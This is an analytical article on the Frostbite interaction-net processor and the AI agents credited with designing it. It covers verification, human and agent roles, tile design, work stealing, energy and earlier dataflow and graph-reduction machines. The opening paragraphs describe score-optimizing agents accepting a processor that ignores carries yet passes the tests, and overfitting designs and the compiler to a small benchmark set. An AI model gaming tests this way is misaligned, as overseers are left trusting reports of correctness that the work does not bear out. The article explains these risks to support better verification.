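AI Beat argues that the most important lesson of auto-arch-tournament concerns verification, not the agent. This applies to any system that searches for a higher score. An agent rewarded only for speed has no reason to reject a processor that ignores carries between the two halves of a long addition. Such a processor can run at a higher clock speed, and it will pass every test that doesn't need one of those carries.

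Correct circuits can also fit the tests too closely. With 37 changes and only ten programs to tune on, the agents could have kept some features that help those programs and little else. They also worked on the compiler, which gave them another way to fit the code in the search set. The held-out set is meant to expose this, and Frostbite's lead was smaller there.

### What each check can miss

The fast model lets agents reject weak ideas quickly. Suppose it simulates a million clock cycles a second and a detailed RTL simulator runs a thousand. If each of the ten search programs takes ten million cycles, testing one proposal takes 100 seconds on the fast model and about 28 hours in the RTL simulator. On one computer, testing all 58 proposals would take 1.6 hours with the fast model and 67 days with the RTL simulator.

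The model gains this speed by leaving out details. It might not record that two circuits need the same memory block in the same cycle, and would then count too few cycles. A model that counts only cycles also doesn't show whether a change lengthens a wire or makes a circuit use more energy. This can make good ideas look bad as well as bad ideas look good. For example, moving two blocks closer together might allow a faster clock, but the change would appear to achieve nothing because the number of cycles would stay the same.

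Comparing the RTL's answers with the model's can reveal a bug in one of them, but it doesn't check the model's speed estimates. A model might predict 100 cycles for a task that takes the RTL 140, even though every result matches. Confirming the estimates would require a proof or measurement that the timing agrees, in addition to any proof that the answers do.

Synthesis then shows how large the circuit is and how fast its clock can run. For example, a change might let a tile do 30 percent more work per cycle but lengthen a chain of gates, forcing the clock to slow by 30 percent. The tile would then work at 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 of its old speed, even though the change looked good in the fast model. Synthesis cannot detect mistakes in what the circuit computes, because it translates a faulty circuit into faulty gates. Wire delays also lowered Frostbite's clock from 800 MHz at synthesis to 500 MHz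 in the layout, so a change that looks best after synthesis may not be best after layout.

All of these checks can miss a shared misunderstanding. If agents write the specification, the RTL and the tests, they could misread the same rule in all three, and the three would still agree. Outside references help because they don't depend on the agents' understanding. SHA-256, for example, has published inputs with their correct fingerprints, so matching them is independent evidence.

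### What Architect Labs proved and what it simulated

Architect Labs says that its AI systems verified Frostbite end to end, and Downing's article is tagged "formal proof", but neither specifies what the proof covers. TechSpot and Faisal describe the simulations but no proof. The company's timeline includes a stage called alignment, which probably means bringing the RTL and Arcmodel into agreement, but engineers can do that by simulation, proof or both.

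The performance figures are all pre-silicon estimates. A proof of correctness could not replace them, because a processor that computes every answer correctly can still be slow or waste power.

The company reported more about how it verified Redwood, its earlier AI accelerator. It used commercial design tools, its own formal verification program, and tests on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to behave like a new design. Every block reached over 95 percent coverage, meaning that the tests exercised that share of its code and of the situations the engineers had listed for testing. The paper *Redwood* (2026) adds that the AI system generated formal proofs. Architect Labs probably used similar methods for Frostbite, but the two designs are so different that Redwood's results are little evidence about Frostbite.

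High coverage is also far from proof that a design is correct. If a circuit has 100 conditions that can each be on or off, two tests could put every condition in both states and reach full coverage by that measure, even though the conditions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

Work on a much simpler processor shows what a full proof would look like. The University of Oxford describes a framework by Tom Melham, Louis-Emile Ploix and Alasdair Armstrong for proving that the processor CHERIoT-Ibex behaves identically to its formal specification. A related talk, *Formal Verification for Processor Cores*, covers about three years of work and outlines the argument for Ibex, a small open-source core. The proof divides a run into stretches between checkpoints and has two main parts:

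1. If the core and the specification agree at one checkpoint, they perform the same memory operations in the same order until the next.
2. The core always reaches another checkpoint.

By induction, the two will always perform the same memory operations when given the same inputs. The researchers checked the induction in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Without the second part, a core that froze after one instruction would satisfy the proof, because it would never do anything wrong.

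Freezing is a particular risk for a machine like Frostbite. Confluence guarantees that every complete run of an interaction net gives the same answer, but a chip with limited memory may be unable to complete the run. Suppose two tiles have full queues, and each must send a pair to the other before it can do anything else. Neither can accept a pair, so both wait forever. Small test programs might never fill the queues, so simulating them could miss the fault.

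A proof for Frostbite would therefore be most valuable if it showed that the tiles, working together, always make progress. A proof about a single block, such as one showing that a queue never loses an entry, would be easier and still useful. Many formal checks are also bounded, meaning they cover every possible behaviour but only for a fixed number of cycles, such as the first 50 after the chip starts. A 50-cycle check would not cover what happens when a queue is full if the queue takes 1,000 cycles to fill.

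### Who decided what

Faisal reports that, according to Architect Labs, no human wrote the architecture. This fits the rest of the evidence, but people still made several decisions that shaped it:

| Stage | People | Agents | Standard tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asked for a new design that would far outperform human ones | None | None |
| Choosing test programs | Picked the five groups, the 25 programs and the split | None reported | Existing benchmarks supplied some of the code |
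| Exploration | Role not reported | Read papers, compared ideas, settled on interaction nets and wrote the PDF | Python ran the models |
| After the first RTL | Deleted the PDF | Produced the RTL that exposed its errors | Probably simulated and synthesized the RTL |
| Specification | Built ASL | Probably wrote much of Arcmodel | None reported |
| Iteration | May have approved changes | Proposed changes and tested them | Git kept the versions apart |
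| RTL and verification | Role not reported | Wrote and revised the RTL and checked it | Probably ran simulations and formal checks |
| Synthesis and layout | Probably chose the 7-nanometre process | Revised the design in response to the results | Probably translated the RTL into gates, placed them and routed the wires |
| Final comparison | Probably chose the reference core and the measures | Role not reported | Probably estimated the power |

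Faisal credits "the team" with writing Arcmodel, which could mean people, agents or both. If engineers wrote most of it, they made many architectural decisions, because a model of the whole system has to specify what each part does. It is also unclear who chose the 37 ideas to keep. Staff may have reviewed each one, or the agents may have accepted any change that improved the score enough. Even then, people would have influenced every choice by deciding what to score.

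MLSysBook's *Design Loops, Design Spaces, and Architectural Claims* treats that kind of choice as part of the architect's job. The architect has to design the loop that produces and tests ideas, including its standards of evidence, its rules for rejecting an idea and the points at which a person decides. By this standard, Architect Labs' staff did important architectural work when they chose the test programs, built the language and set the goal, even if they never specified a circuit. MLSysBook's *What the Architect Owns* adds that a prompt that looks like a simple list of targets also contains assumptions about workloads, software and manufacturing.

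Electronic design automation (EDA), the software that turns RTL into a layout, also contributed a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says that no chip designed after the mid-1980s would exist without it. EDA tools placed and connected millions of gates automatically long before AI agents existed. Frostbite is new in that agents chose what to put through those tools and revised it when the results were poor.

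Neither TechSpot nor Faisal names the AI models behind the agents or reports how long the project took or what it cost. Redwood took under two weeks from a human-written specification, and Architect Labs said it could regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of most changes to that specification. The company announced Frostbite 83 days after Redwood, but work on Frostbite could have started before Redwood was announced. Without the project's duration and the cost of running the agents, outsiders can't work out how much cheaper the process was than employing a human team.

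### "Zero architectural priors"

Architect Labs says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors". TechSpot takes this to mean that the agents had no starting design, a reading consistent with everything Architect Labs has reported. The company did not give the agents an existing processor to improve, as auto-arch-tournament did, or a human specification to implement, as it had done for Redwood.

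The phrase is false if it means the agents started without ideas about architecture. They read research papers before choosing a concept, and any capable language model has learned a lot about processors from its training. Interaction nets were already 36 years old. Frostbite also has familiar features, such as a grid of tiles and shared L3 caches, though that alone doesn't show where the agents got them.

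TechSpot reports that programmers write for Frostbite in Vine, a language from Tendrils Compute, Architect Labs' rival in interaction-net processors. Nexithon Technologies dates Tendrils' funding announcement to 10 November, eight days before Frostbite's. The funding announcement came too late to inspire a design that already had a finished layout, but Vine is older, and Architect Labs recommends an essay by Tendrils on why interaction nets suit hardware. Other people had therefore already connected interaction nets with processor design, and the agents may have found the idea in the literature, though none of this shows what they read.

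People's choices could also have steered the agents towards that idea. Architect Labs grouped its test programs by how they expose parallel work, and three of the five groups (parallel, staged and recursive) contain programs that can usually do many things at once. These groups account for 18 of the 25 programs and seven of the ten in the search set. The agents would have had much less reason to choose a machine that rewrites many pairs at the same time if the search set had been full of programs like SHA-256. Making performance per watt the main measure has a similar effect, because it favours several small, slow units over one large, fast core.

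An experiment could separate these influences. Architect Labs could run the exploration stage 20 times with the same programs and count how often the agents choose interaction nets. It could then repeat the runs without papers on interaction nets, and again with a search set of mostly sequential programs. If the agents still chose interaction nets without the papers, that would be some evidence that they can work out the case for such a machine themselves, although the models would still know about interaction nets from their training. If the choice changed with the search set, much of the credit for the architecture would belong to the people who picked the programs.

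## How the Frostbite processor works

ITBear's *AI自研CPU架构Frostbite 模拟能效达4.59倍* (2026) describes Frostbite as a grid of small, identical processing tiles, each with a little memory of its own, connected by a network on the chip. Architect Labs plans to publish the RTL and the instruction set later. Until then, outsiders have to infer much of what happens inside a tile from what any machine needs to run interaction nets.

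### Inside a tile

A tile needs at least a memory for nodes, a queue for active pairs, and a circuit that applies the rewrite rules. Taelin's HVM2, for example, stores a node with two auxiliary ports in 64 bits, half for each port. In each half, three bits give the type of whatever the wire leads to, and the other 29 usually give its address. An active pair also takes 64 bits. With this format, 16 kilobytes of memory would hold 2,048 nodes. Each queue entry would include the types of both nodes, and two three-bit types make only 64 combinations, so a small table could select the rule.

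Suppose a program calls a function that adds one to its input, and the input is 7. One constructor represents the function and another represents the call. A tile could handle the call like this:

1. A wire joins the principal ports of the two constructors. They are now an active pair, and the tile puts them in its queue.
2. When the pair reaches the front, the tile looks up the rule for two constructors and reads both nodes from its local memory.
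3. The rule removes the constructors and joins up their wires. One wire now runs from the 7 to the Add-one node inside the function, and another from Add-one's output to the place for the result.
4. The tile marks the constructors' memory as free.
5. The wire from the 7 ends at Add-one's principal port, so these two nodes form a new active pair, which goes into the queue.
6. When that pair's turn comes, the tile's arithmetic circuit computes 8 and the tile attaches it to the result wire. If that wire ends at another node's principal port, a third active pair appears.

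HVM2 needed about ten clock cycles for each rewrite on a conventional core. At that rate, a Frostbite tile running at 500 MHz would do 50 million rewrites a second, an eighth of HVM2's speed on one thread of an Apple M3 Max. Frostbite's speed therefore depends on doing several steps of a rewrite in the same cycle, such as reading both nodes at once from separate blocks of memory.

### What the instructions are for

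A conventional core fetches and decodes an instruction for every small step, such as a load or an addition. In an interaction net, the types of the two nodes determine what happens next, which means many rewrites might need no instruction.

The processor still needs a description of each function, because calling a function by name builds a new copy of its net. Frostbite's instructions probably include these descriptions, along with the arithmetic operations. The tiles seem to fetch instructions of some kind, since ITBear reports that fetching, decoding and issuing them takes 6 percent of Frostbite's energy. The share is 27 percent in the reference core.

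### From four tiles to sixteen

A quad has four tiles in a two-by-two grid and four nodes of L3 cache. Dexter (2026) reported in *В 4,6 раза эффективнее обычного процессора* that it covers 0.792 mm². The full design has 16 tiles in a four-by-four grid. Four quads would take up about 3.2 mm², not counting any extra circuits that connect them. Architect Labs benchmarked only the quad.

The L3 nodes probably hold whatever doesn't fit in the tiles' local memories, including large data structures and the descriptions of functions. But a quad can't hold very much. The densest memory cell in TSMC's 7-nanometre process takes 0.027 square micrometres per bit. A quad made entirely of these cells would store about 3.7 million bytes, less than the 4 million bytes in a list of a million 32-bit numbers. A real quad also needs circuits to run the memory and do the computing, so its capacity must be well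 below that limit. Programs with large data sets would have to use main memory, where a conventional core also loses a lot of time and energy.

Messages also travel further in a larger grid. If each tile connects directly only to the tiles above, below and beside it, a message between two randomly chosen tiles crosses 1.3 links on average in a quad and 2.7 in the 16-tile grid. Keeping connected nodes in the same tile or in neighbouring ones therefore matters more as the grid grows.

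Two tiles may change the two ends of a wire between them at the same time, so these changes must be coordinated. HVM2 does this with atomic operations. Another solution is to keep a small record of each such wire in one tile and send every change there, which requires extra memory accesses and messages. Neither ITBear nor Dexter states which method Frostbite uses.

### Work stealing

Programs rarely give every tile the same amount of work. In Frostbite, a tile first does its own tasks. When it runs out, it takes some from a neighbour, and if the neighbours have none to spare, it becomes inactive to save energy. Taking a neighbour's tasks is known as work stealing, a technique software has used for decades. PC Format notes that work stealing removes the need for a central scheduler, a circuit that would have to track every tile's queue and hand out the work.

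For example, suppose a quad has tiles A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row. A has eight active pairs, B has two, and C and D have one each. In this simplified example, each rewrite takes one step and creates no new pairs. At the start of a step, a tile with an empty queue can take one pair from a neighbour that has at least two. D is diagonally opposite A, so it can take pairs only from B and C.

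| Step | Tile A | Tile B | Tile C | Tile D | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own pair | Own pair | Own pair | Own pair | 8 |
| 2 | Own pair | Own pair | Pair from A | Inactive | 5 |
| 3 | Own pair | Pair from A | Pair from A | Inactive | 2 |
| 4 | Own pair | Pair from A | Inactive | Inactive | 0 |

The quad finishes in four steps. Without stealing it would take eight, because A would do all of its own work. Perfect sharing would take three, but D gets nothing after the first step because B and C never have a pair to spare. In a 16-tile grid, work that starts in one corner must cross at least six links to reach the opposite corner, so a short burst of work could end before any reaches the most distant tiles.

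Stealing and powering down improve different things. Suppose a rewrite uses one unit of energy, a tile that waits with its clock running uses 0.4 units per step, an inactive tile uses 0.05, and moving a pair to a neighbour uses 0.25. The 12 rewrites would then have these total costs:

| Design | Steps | Energy if idle tiles stay on | Energy if idle tiles power down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stealing | 8 | 20.0 | 13.0 |
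| Stealing | 4 | 14.6 | 13.2 |

With these numbers, powering down raises performance per watt by about half even without stealing. Adding stealing halves the time for almost the same energy, which doubles performance per area but hardly changes performance per watt. Stealing would help less if moving work took more time or energy. A stolen pair's wires may still lead back to the tile it came from, in which case each later rewrite could need another message. Stealing a function call that will grow into thousands of rewrites is therefore much more worthwhile than stealing a single addition.

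The assumed 0.4 for a waiting tile roughly matches ITBear's report that distributing the clock signal takes 41 percent of Frostbite's energy. Stopping a tile's clock saves most of that energy. Cutting the tile's power would also stop the current that leaks through its transistors, but it would erase the local memory, which may hold nodes that other tiles still need. Frostbite probably either keeps an inactive tile's memory powered or moves its contents elsewhere before cutting the power.

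Work stealing is the main example of a feature the agents devised unprompted. TechSpot says nobody had asked for it, and ITBear reports that the human designers had not explicitly specified it. Some of the hardware and runtime features in the design surprised Architect Labs, which thought people would have had difficulty devising them. Work stealing is weak evidence for that view, because it is a well-known solution to uneven loads and the agents had been reading research papers. It more strongly suggests that the agents could recognize a problem in their own design and apply a known solution without instructions.

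A mistake in the handover could lose a pair or rewrite it twice. ASL, the company's specification language, could help rule this out because, according to ITBear, software can translate it into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. ITBear does not list the properties the agents proved.

### Where the energy goes

Frostbite has no hardware to find independent instructions or to keep copies of changeable data coherent. It instead needs queues, circuits for stealing work, a network between tiles, and extra rewrites to copy values.

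ITBear reports how both processors use energy, averaged over 20 programs. Memory takes 57 percent of the energy in the reference core and 38 percent in Frostbite. The network and schedulers take 26 percent in Frostbite. The clock takes 49 percent in the reference core and 41 percent in Frostbite. The clock figures must overlap with the others, because the reference core's shares add up to 133 percent. Clock wires run through every part of a processor, so the same energy can count as both clock energy and, for example, memory energy.

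These percentages become more informative when combined with the 4.59-fold advantage in performance per watt. If the reference core uses 100 units of energy for a task, Frostbite uses 100/4.59, or about 21.8. Leaving out the overlapping clock figures, the shares work out as follows:

| Part | Reference core | Frostbite | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 57.0 | 8.3 | 48.7 |
| Fetching, decoding and issuing instructions | 27.0 | 1.3 | 25.7 |
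| Network and schedulers | None listed | 5.7 | −5.7 |
| Everything else, including arithmetic | 16.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100.0 | 21.8 | 78.2 |

This calculation is rough, because the shares cover 20 programs and the 4.59 figure covers 25. Memory accounts for about 62 percent of the net saving and instruction handling for about 33 percent, a gap large enough that some error would not change which is larger. If Frostbite had removed all the energy that the reference core spends on instructions and changed nothing else, its advantage would have been only about 1.4 times (1/0.73).

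So most of the estimated gain comes from memory. It isn't clear from the breakdown why Frostbite's memory uses so much less energy. Single ownership may account for much of the saving, because it lets data stay in small memories beside the circuits that use it. But reading a small memory takes less energy than reading a large one in any processor. If the reference core has caches sized for large programs and the test programs are small, a conventional core with smaller caches might achieve part of the same saving.

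ITBear reports that the power estimates were initially off by nearly 250 percent, and that repeated automatic corrections brought the error below 5 percent. There was no chip to measure, so the error was probably the difference between the fast model and a more detailed simulation of the circuit. Their agreement is useful, but both could contain the same mistake, such as a wrong assumption about the energy in the wires.

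### Ablations

Architect Labs' ablations, tests that remove one feature at a time, could help show how much each feature contributes. The reports by ITBear, Dexter, Faisal and TechSpot don't include the results, so this remains unclear.

The most useful ablations would turn off work stealing and idle power-down separately and then together. In the four-tile example, idle power-down saved 7 units of energy without work stealing but only 1.4 with it, so a single test of idle power-down would be misleading about its value. Replacing the local memories with one shared memory of the same total size would test Architect Labs' argument that locality saves energy.

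### Why the clock slowed from 800 to 500 MHz

Frostbite's clock reached 800 MHz at synthesis, or 1.25 nanoseconds per cycle. The final layout, also for a 7-nanometre process, needs 2 nanoseconds per cycle, so it runs at 500 MHz. Synthesis happens before the gates are placed, so it has to estimate the delay in the wires.

For example, suppose the gates in the slowest chain take 1 nanosecond in total, and synthesis allows another 0.25 nanoseconds for wires. If the wires in the finished layout take 1 nanosecond, the clock falls from 800 to 500 MHz even though the gates are the same.

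A wire's delay can easily exceed its estimate, because doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge needed to change its voltage, which makes the delay about four times as long. Engineers can reduce the delay by dividing a long wire into sections with amplifying gates between them, but those gates add some delay of their own and use power. Crowded areas also make wires longer by forcing them to take detours.

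The problem is more severe in advanced manufacturing processes, where wires are thinner. Halving a wire's width and height quadruples its resistance per millimetre. WikiChip Fuse reported in 2020 that AMD needed new methods of placing gates and routing wires when it moved its Zen 2 processors to 7 nanometres.

The clock signal also adds delay. Synthesis usually models it as reaching every part of the circuit at the same instant, but in a real layout it arrives slightly earlier in some places than in others, so the clock cycle needs a safety margin.

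Frostbite's tiles should keep most wires short, because a tile and one L3 node together would fit in a square less than half a millimetre wide. Messages to other tiles can take several cycles, so the slowest chain may lie inside a tile, perhaps between the memory and the circuit that applies the rules. According to ITBear, the 800 MHz figure comes from an early stage of synthesis, so features that the agents added later, as well as wires, could have lengthened the chain.

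Even 800 MHz would be slow for a modern processor; the fastest Zen 2 chips reached 4.7 GHz on a 7-nanometre process. A slow clock reduces performance per watt less than it reduces speed, because the energy needed to switch the circuits for one rewrite depends little on how long the rewrite takes. But it lowers performance per area almost in proportion, and it most affects programs with long sequential chains, where extra tiles cannot make up for the slower steps.

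### What software can run

Frostbite runs programs compiled from Vine. It cannot run existing x86 or Arm programs, and most of them would need more than recompiling. A C program can store a number at one address and then read it through any pointer to that address. To preserve this behaviour, a straightforward translation would pass the whole memory from one operation to the next as a single value with one owner. The translated program would be correct, but its memory operations would have to run one after another, which would remove most of the parallelism. Running x86 or Arm code in an emulator, a program that imitates another processor, would cause a similar problem. Developers would get the most from Frostbite by rewriting their software in a language such as Vine.

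Frostbite does not have an operating system yet. An operating system has to divide the processor among several programs, keep them out of each other's data and manage devices such as disks and network connections. Architect Labs plans to release a preliminary one, along with a website where people can run Frostbite programs on FPGAs.

Interaction nets could make part of this job easier, because two programs with no wire between them cannot affect each other's results, and the system could pause a program by setting aside its active pairs. But the programs would still share tiles, memory and the network. A program that kept creating new nodes could fill the local memories, and work stealing could spread that program across the whole grid, so the operating system would need to limit how much of the machine each program can use.

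## Earlier machines of this kind and what the agents added

Architect Labs describes Frostbite as "discovered, designed, and verified end-to-end by AI", but engineers have designed processors that compute by passing values along a graph, or by rewriting one, since the 1970s. *A Network of Microprocessors to Execute Reduction Languages* (Mago, 1976) described a processor built from two networks of identical cells, one a line and the other a tree. Each cell had modest processing power and very little storage, much like a Frostbite tile. In the following decades, engineers built working dataflow computers and graph-reduction machines, but neither kind displaced conventional processors.

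### Dataflow computers

A dataflow computer runs each instruction as soon as its inputs arrive. To compute (a + b) × (c − d), it sends a and b to the addition and c and d to the subtraction. These can run in either order or at the same time, and the multiplication runs once it has both results. Each value travels in a packet called a token, which also carries the address of the instruction that needs it.

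Loops make this harder because several rounds can run at once, and the a from round 5 must not be matched with the b from round 6. Each token therefore also needs a tag that identifies its round and function call. Arvind's group at MIT and a group led by John Gurd and Ian Watson at Manchester developed this tagged-token design independently. The Manchester prototype began working in 1981. It could run realistic programs, and those with enough parallelism sped up well as the researchers added arithmetic units.

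Bringing the inputs together took a lot of work. A conventional instruction specifies the two registers it reads, so the core can access them directly. When a token for a two-input instruction arrived, the Manchester machine had to look for a partner with the same tag and destination, and store the token if it found none. The expression above has three two-input operations, so it needs six of these lookups, three of which fail.

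MIT's later machine, Monsoon, built with Motorola around 1990, removed the search. The compiler gave each two-input instruction a fixed slot in a block of memory reserved for that function call, and the first token to arrive waited there for the second. In 1993 James Hicks and colleagues at MIT reported speed-ups of more than seven on eight Monsoon processors for most of the programs they tried. But one Monsoon processor took up to three times as many clock cycles as a conventional MIPS R3000 running equivalent C or Fortran programs. Monsoon also ran at 10 MHz, while early R3000 workstations ran at 25 MHz. In the worst cases the R3000 was therefore about 7.5 times as fast as one Monsoon processor, and eight Monsoon processors would have done little more than match it.

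Poor locality was part of the reason. Every result had to pass through Monsoon's eight-stage pipeline before another instruction could use it, so a chain of dependent instructions could advance only once every eight cycles. The processor needed at least eight independent chains to stay busy, and switching between them lost much of the benefit of keeping recent values in registers.

Programs could also have too much parallelism. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices produces a million independent results. A machine that starts on all of them at once needs memory for at least a million waiting tokens. If that memory fills up, the tokens that would free space may be unable to enter it. The Manchester group added a throttle that held back new work, and MIT's compiler limited how many iterations of a loop could be in progress at once.

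Designers of conventional processors then adopted the most useful part of the idea, which was to run instructions when their inputs are ready. An out-of-order core does this only within a window of at most a few hundred instructions. Yale Patt, Wen-mei Hwu and Michael Shebanow called their 1985 design for such a core "restricted data flow". The window limits the number of waiting values, and the core can still run existing software. Full dataflow is still used in specialized products such as NextSilicon's Maverick-2 and in experiments. *OR-1 dataflow CPU sketch*, from nonbinary.computer, describes one such experiment, which applies lessons learned since the 1980s to the tagged-token design.

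### Graph-reduction machines

Graph-reduction machines are closer to Frostbite because they rewrite the program itself. They were built for functional languages, in which a program is an expression and running it means simplifying that expression. Suppose a function doubles its input by adding it to itself, and the input is 2 + 3. The machine replaces the call with an addition whose inputs both point to the same 2 + 3 node. When the machine evaluates that node, it overwrites the node with 5, so it computes 2 + 3 only once.

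SKIM, which researchers at Cambridge built by 1980, rewrote graphs made from a few basic operations. David Turner had shown in 1979 how to compile a functional language into them. The main three are:

- I x → x
- K x y → x
- S f g x → f x (g x)

The S rule uses x twice. SKIM stored two pointers to the same x, whereas an interaction net would need a node to copy it. Each rule does very little, so even a short program needs many rewrites.

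ALICE, which John Darlington and Mike Reeve of Imperial College London described in 1981, spread this work over many processors. It kept the graph as packets in a shared pool, and any free processor could take a ready packet and rewrite it. This balanced the load well, but the processors had to reach the pool through a switching network, so even simple steps required a lot of communication. GRIP, which Simon Peyton Jones and colleagues started at University College London in the mid-1980s, joined conventional Motorola processors to memory units that could perform graph operations themselves. Its processors could work on larger pieces of the program before exchanging data, and it achieved real speed-ups on parallel programs.

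Better compilers removed much of the reason for such machines. In 1984 Lennart Augustsson and Thomas Johnsson published the G-machine, a way to translate graph reduction into ordinary instructions. The compiler could then do many small rewrites in advance and keep intermediate values in registers. Peyton Jones later led work on GHC, the Haskell compiler that beat HVM2 in Taelin's single-threaded comparison.

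The Reduceron showed that specialized hardware could still do well. Matthew Naylor and Colin Runciman built it on an FPGA at the University of York. It used several memories in parallel, so it could do all the rewriting for a function call in about one cycle. It ran at a little under 100 MHz and was roughly a quarter as fast as GHC's code on an Intel processor of about 3 GHz, which means it did seven or eight times as much work per clock cycle. A custom chip might have run the same design three or four times as fast as the FPGA, roughly matching the Intel processor, but designing one would have cost far more than a university project could usually afford.

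### Which of these problems remain

Ordinary chips also improved too quickly for most rivals to keep up. John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that processor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. At that rate it rose more than fivefold in four years, so a team that set out to build a machine five times as fast as the ordinary chips of the time would have had no advantage left if the work took four years.

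Architect Labs exaggerates when it says that single-core performance has largely stalled since the early 2000s. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that growth slowed to 23 percent a year until 2011 and 12 percent a year until 2015, for a total gain of about eightfold. Growth then fell to about 3.5 percent a year, or 15 percent over four years, so there is now much more time to prove a new design than there was for the Manchester machine or ALICE.

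Interaction nets also avoid the search that slowed the Manchester machine, because the two nodes in an active pair already share a wire. Some operations still have to wait for their inputs. In HVM2, for example, an addition holds the first number it receives until the other arrives, as a slot in Monsoon did. Locality and excess parallelism remain difficult, because the rules determine which pairs can run but not where to put them or which to run first.

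The software problem hasn't changed much either. Nexithon Technologies reports that engineers discussing Tendrils Compute's funding compared its planned processor with the Transputer, the PlayStation 3's Cell, Parallella and GreenArrays, all unusual parallel chips that struggled to attract programmers.

### Tendrils Compute and earlier plans for interaction-net hardware

Researchers connected interaction nets with parallel machines long before Tendrils. *Implementing Interaction Nets in MONSTR* (Banach and Papadopoulos, 1997) translated the nets into MONSTR, a graph-rewriting system intended to run efficiently on a distributed machine. MONSTR came out of Flagship, the successor project to ALICE. The personal web page *inet processor*, online by February 2026, argues, much as Architect Labs does, that a processor should not treat all memory as equally close, because data takes time to cross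 a chip.

Nils Cremer's Tendrils proposal, which he made while still looking for co-founders, went much further. It described a processor for interaction nets that would keep each value as close as possible to where the program uses it and share a growing computation with neighbouring cores. It also dropped the out-of-order machinery and gave lower energy use as a reason for keeping data local. These ideas make up most of the argument for Frostbite, and they include a general form of the sharing between neighbours that Architect Labs' agents later chose.

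Vine and Tendrils' design were almost certainly public before Frostbite. InfoQ covered Vine in March 2025, 20 months before the Frostbite announcement. By September 2026, the investor F4 Fund had described Tendrils' design as a general-purpose architecture that scales to thousands of cores and relies on local operations and built-in parallelism. Tech.eu's *Tendrils Compute raises $30M to “redo the CPU”* (2026) reported the company's funding a week before Architect Labs announced Frostbite.

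There is no sign of a business relationship between Architect Labs and Tendrils. Different venture firms led their funding rounds, Kindred Ventures for Architect Labs and Benchmark for Tendrils. Architect Labs cites Tendrils' essay "On Interaction Nets" only as an introduction to the subject, and it would not have needed a partnership to use Vine, which is open source.

Vine was still a large contribution, giving the Frostbite project a working compiler for ordinary-looking programs and the IVM, whose results engineers could compare with the new processor's. Nexithon Technologies argues that the processor design is the cheapest thing Tendrils owns and that the compiler, libraries and developers' patience will matter more. If so, one of the hardest parts was already partly done when the agents began.

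Tendrils also showed how much parallelism a small Vine program can contain. In its demonstration, nested loops over lists of 200 items had an average of 274 steps ready at once. With the same code and lists ten times as long, the average was 2,739. This increase would be expected if the total work grows with the square of the list's length while the critical path grows in proportion to the length. But a quad has four tiles, so nearly all of those steps would have to wait, and the order in which the tiles took them would determine how much memory they needed.

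### Work stealing before Frostbite

That ordering problem is one reason people developed work stealing. Warren Burton and Ronan Sleep proposed an early version in 1981 for running functional programs on a network of processors. An idle processor could take work from a neighbour. Robert Halstead used a similar method in the 1980s for Multilisp, a parallel version of the language Lisp.

In the usual scheme, each processor works on its newest task first, and an idle processor steals the oldest task from another. Suppose a search splits in two at each of 20 levels. A processor that always takes the newest task follows one branch to the end and has only about 20 tasks waiting. If it finished each level before starting the next, it would have up to 2²⁰ (about a million) waiting. The oldest task is usually near the top of the search, so one theft provides a lot of work and processors rarely need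 to steal again.

Robert Blumofe and Charles Leiserson proved in 1994 that, for a broad class of programs, work stealing on *p* processors takes an expected time of at most the total work divided by *p*, plus a constant multiple of the critical path. It needs at most *p* times the memory that one processor needs. Work stealing can therefore prevent the excess parallelism that filled the memories of dataflow machines.

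The proof doesn't apply directly to Frostbite. It assumes that an idle processor tries to take work from any other processor, chosen at random, while a Frostbite tile takes work only from its neighbours. It also assumes that tasks depend on each other in a fairly orderly way, but the active pairs in a net don't have to. The memory guarantee depends on the order in which each tile works through its queue, which Architect Labs has not yet described.

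Both parts of Frostbite's version also had precedents. In 2007 Sanjeev Kumar and colleagues at Intel proposed Carbon, which moved task queues and stealing into hardware. In simulations of a 64-core chip, it ran one group of benchmarks 68 percent faster, and another 109 percent faster, than the best software scheduler they tested. In Taelin's HVM2, an idle thread can steal active pairs from another. Combining these in a processor for interaction nets was a sensible step that an engineer who knew both systems could easily have taken.

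### What is new

Most of Frostbite's known features have a clear predecessor:

| Feature of Frostbite | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Programs that run as interaction nets | Lafont, 1990 |
| Many identical cells with little storage each | Mago, 1976 |
| Hardware that rewrites a program's graph | SKIM, 1980 |
| Idle processors taking work from neighbours | Burton and Sleep, 1981 |
| Work stealing in hardware | Carbon, 2007 |
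| A compiler from ordinary-looking code to nets | Vine, public by March 2025 |
| A processor for nets that keeps data local and shares work with neighbours | Cremer's proposal, before Tendrils had a team |

In what Architect Labs has described so far, the agents didn't discover a new principle of computing. The word "discovered" is reasonable if it means that they found a neglected idea in the literature and recognized that it suited the goal. Human architects do this too, and choosing well among thousands of old ideas is a useful skill.

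The evidence that Frostbite combines known ideas in a new way is mixed. Cremer had already proposed the broad combination of interaction nets, local memory and sharing between neighbouring cores. Frostbite may still combine smaller features in new ways, such as in how a tile stores nodes or resolves a wire between two tiles. Outsiders can check this once Architect Labs publishes the RTL and instruction set.

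The best-supported claim is that Frostbite is a new complete implementation. It appears to be the first general-purpose interaction-net processor to reach a factory layout. Tendrils had announced no tapeout date or manufacturing partner when it raised its money. Finishing a design requires thousands of decisions that a proposal can leave open, and it lets engineers check claims about efficiency by simulating the design in detail. The Reduceron's designers had a promising machine but stopped at an FPGA. If agents make the remaining work much cheaper, engineers could test many abandoned architectures more fairly.

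Architect Labs also claims that people would have struggled to devise some of the features. It argues that the agents could search previously inaccessible designs because they could change software and hardware together. This is a good argument, since some changes help only in combination, and a company with separate compiler and hardware teams can miss them.

If a tile stored each port of a node in 16 bits instead of HVM2's 32, 16 kilobytes would hold 4,096 two-port nodes, twice as many. Three of the 16 bits would hold the type, leaving 13 for the address. That gives 8,192 addresses, enough for every node in the tile and 4,096 wires to other tiles. Programs that needed more of those wires would fail unless the compiler and runtime kept most connected nodes in the same tile. An agent might find this improvement if it could edit the compiler and runtime as well as the node format, but would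 reject it if it could change only the format.

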